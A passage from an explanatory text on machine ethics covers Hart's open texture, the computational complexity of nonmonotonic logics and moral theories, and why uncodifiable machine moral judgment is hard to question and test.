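In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He later used the term *open texture* for the way general words have clear cases but leave others undecided.

We can put the rule into logic:

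∀x (Vehicle(x) ∧ InPark(x) → Forbidden(x)).

A perfect reasoner can apply a rule banning vehicles from a park to a pair of roller skates only after someone has decided whether Vehicle(skates) is true. Defining "vehicle" moves the problem to the words in the definition. If a vehicle is "a machine with wheels that carries a person", the park-keeper must still decide whether a skateboard is a machine, and must also turn away wheelchairs.

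An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, so a park-keeper who lets one in to collect an injured child is making an exception to the rule, not deciding what "vehicle" means. Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart in the same year, imagined citizens who want to put a Second World War military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is also a vehicle, but we have to ask what the rule is for to decide whether it forbids the memorial. A machine may therefore classify an object correctly and still apply the rule badly.

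Moral rules contain many open-textured words. Nora told her language model not to lie for her unless a lie would protect someone from serious harm. A bullet wound is serious harm and a moment's boredom is not, but public humiliation or the loss of a month's wages might be. MedEthEx did not need a definition of serious harm only because people had already assigned the harm a number.

Where the programmer puts the word "not" in a logic program can also settle doubtful cases without anybody noticing. A program that forbids only what it can prove to be a vehicle lets the roller skates in, because it can't prove they are. A program that forbids everything it can't prove *not* to be a vehicle keeps them out.

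Hart thought that the law leaves judges to make a choice in such cases. McDowell thinks a person may be seeing a hard case correctly, and not just deciding what to say, even if argument can't settle the disagreement and all she can finally say to her opponent is "But don't you see?" For a machine's designer, Hart's view implies that somebody with authority should make the choice about the roller skates. But if McDowell is right about humiliation, the machine may get the answer wrong even though no definition proves it wrong.

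### How long the reasoning takes

Even if someone has written all the rules, listed the facts and settled every doubtful word, the machine still has to work out what follows. Computer scientists have measured how quickly this work can grow in the worst case, meaning for the hardest problems of a given size.

| System | Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional defeasible logic | Does this conclusion follow? | Linear time |
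| Normal answer set programs | Is there an answer set? | NP-complete |
| Normal answer set programs | Is this conclusion in every answer set? | coNP-complete |
| Propositional default logic | Is there an extension? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Propositional default logic | Is this conclusion in every extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

"Propositional" means that the rules concern whole statements, such as "Karl is violent", and don't use "all" or "some". In a normal answer set program, each rule has at most one conclusion, as in the programs for Nora's visitor.

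A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check evidence that the answer is "yes". A computer can find an answer set by guessing which of the statements that appear after "not" are true and then checking the guess. With 4 such statements there are 16 possible guesses, and with 40 there are more than a trillion. Solvers avoid trying most of them, but the problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest in NP. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for such problems, and most computer scientists think none exists. To show that a conclusion is in *every* answer set, a solver must rule out any answer set that lacks it. This problem is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that an NP-complete problem has no solution.

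Default logic is harder because checking even a single guess is difficult. A default applies only if its justification is consistent with the guessed extension, and testing consistency may require a long search. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that the problems for propositional default logic are one level higher than those for normal answer set programs, which is what the 2 in the symbols indicates. Even a computer that could test consistency instantly would still have to search among guesses.

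Michael Maher showed in 2001 that one can compute the conclusions of propositional defeasible logic in linear time, so a theory twice as long takes about twice as long to process. The logic is fast because, when two rules conflict and neither is stronger, it draws neither conclusion. If Nora has promised to meet Paul and to drive her sister at the same time, it doesn't follow that she ought to meet Paul or that she ought to drive her sister. The logic also can't express the conclusion that she ought to do one or the other, which cautious reasoning in default logic would reach.

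*First-order* default logic, which adds "all" and "some", has a limit that no amount of time would remove. Ordinary first-order logic has a complete proof procedure, so a computer that lists proofs one after another will eventually reach a proof of anything that follows. Reiter showed in 1980 that default logic has no such procedure. To see why, let A be any first-order sentence and C a new statement that does not occur in it. Consider a theory with no facts and one default, which allows us to conclude C as long as A is consistent.

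1. C follows from this theory exactly when A is consistent.
2. Suppose that a complete proof procedure existed. If A is consistent, the procedure would eventually confirm C.
3. If A is inconsistent, an ordinary search for proofs will eventually find a contradiction.
4. By running both searches at once, a computer could find out whether any sentence A is consistent.
5. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every sentence.

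So the procedure supposed in step 2 can't exist. The difficulty is that defaults apply as long as nothing rules them out, which is also what makes them useful. A program can avoid the limit if it deals with a finite list of people and acts, because it can then replace "all" and "some" with statements about each one. It could handle every example about Nora this way.

Jakob Stenseke extended this kind of analysis from logics to moral theories in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024). He examined problems drawn from consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, from duty-based ethics and from virtue ethics. Most were intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve them grew too fast for any realistic computer. They were hard partly because of the number of possible combinations, uncertainty about the facts and the need to predict how other people will respond.

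Moral choices can be hard to compute because options combine in so many ways. Suppose Nora has one free afternoon and forty neighbours who need help, each for a different length of time. She could choose from more than a trillion groups of neighbours. In practice she could start with those who would benefit most per minute and do nearly as much good as possible. Such shortcuts work well when the aim is to maximise total benefit, since a plan that achieves 99 per cent of it is still a good plan. They work less well for prohibitions, since a plan that violates one person's rights is not a good plan even if it respects everyone else's.

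Human brains also have limited time, so these results don't show that people can do something that machines can't. Stenseke uses this limit to constrain theories of human morality. If a theory implies that people solve intractable problems whenever they make a moral judgment, it probably misdescribes what they do.

### Judgments that nobody can state as rules

Nora recognises Paul's voice on the telephone, but she can't state a rule that would let a stranger recognise it. A computer trained on recordings can recognise it too, and its programmers can't state the rule either. The same could be true of moral judgment. Guarini's network sorted killings into acceptable and unacceptable without any written principle. Even McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism might give scientists good reason to expect certain behaviour from a person. He denies only that a formula people could state must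 be able to explain rational judgment.

Dancy's theory of how people learn moral words also leaves room for such a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith that people could not learn to apply "right" to endless new acts unless those acts had something in common. Dancy replies that people may learn typical features instead. A penguin can't fly, but it shares enough features with typical birds to count as a bird. A program could likewise compare a new act with typical right and wrong acts, without relying on any feature that all right acts share.

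Every program is a finite text, so a program that gave the right verdict for every act anyone could describe to it would show that morality is codifiable, if "codifiable" means only that some finite text determines the answers. One could write down axioms for each kind of step the program takes and deduce its verdicts from them. If no finite set of statements of any kind can yield all the right verdicts, no such program can exist. By the same reasoning, if the brain does only what a computer could do, no human being could judge every case correctly either. But a machine might still judge as well as a wise person.

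"Codifiable" usually means that people could state, understand and use the rules. A billion numbers from a neural network are not a code in this sense, even if they determine the right answer every time. They resemble Leibowitz's set of all right acts, which separates right from wrong without explaining the difference. Morality may therefore be computable even if people cannot codify it.

A machine of this kind would be hard to question. If it tells Nora to stay with the stranger, Paul can ask why, but the only exact answer is a long calculation. As with a language model, any simpler reason the machine gave might have played no part in the verdict. With a written rule, Paul could see that the ambulance removes the reason for staying, or argue that the rule should mention how long he had been waiting.

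It would also be hard to check. The dilemma MedEthEx handled had only 18 possible cases, so a doctor could look at them all. If a case has 100 features, each present or absent, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. A computer that tested a million every second would need about 40 million billion years to test them all. A written rule can make such testing unnecessary. Anyone who reads Kant's one-line program for the visitor can see that it forbids the lie whatever else is true.

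Without such a rule, testers have to rely on samples. If a machine makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it errs in fewer than 1 per cent of cases like those. But if a kind of exception occurs once in 10,000 cases, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that the sample contains one. Testers can look for rare exceptions deliberately, as Anderson and Anderson could have done with the child in the road, but they have to think of them first.
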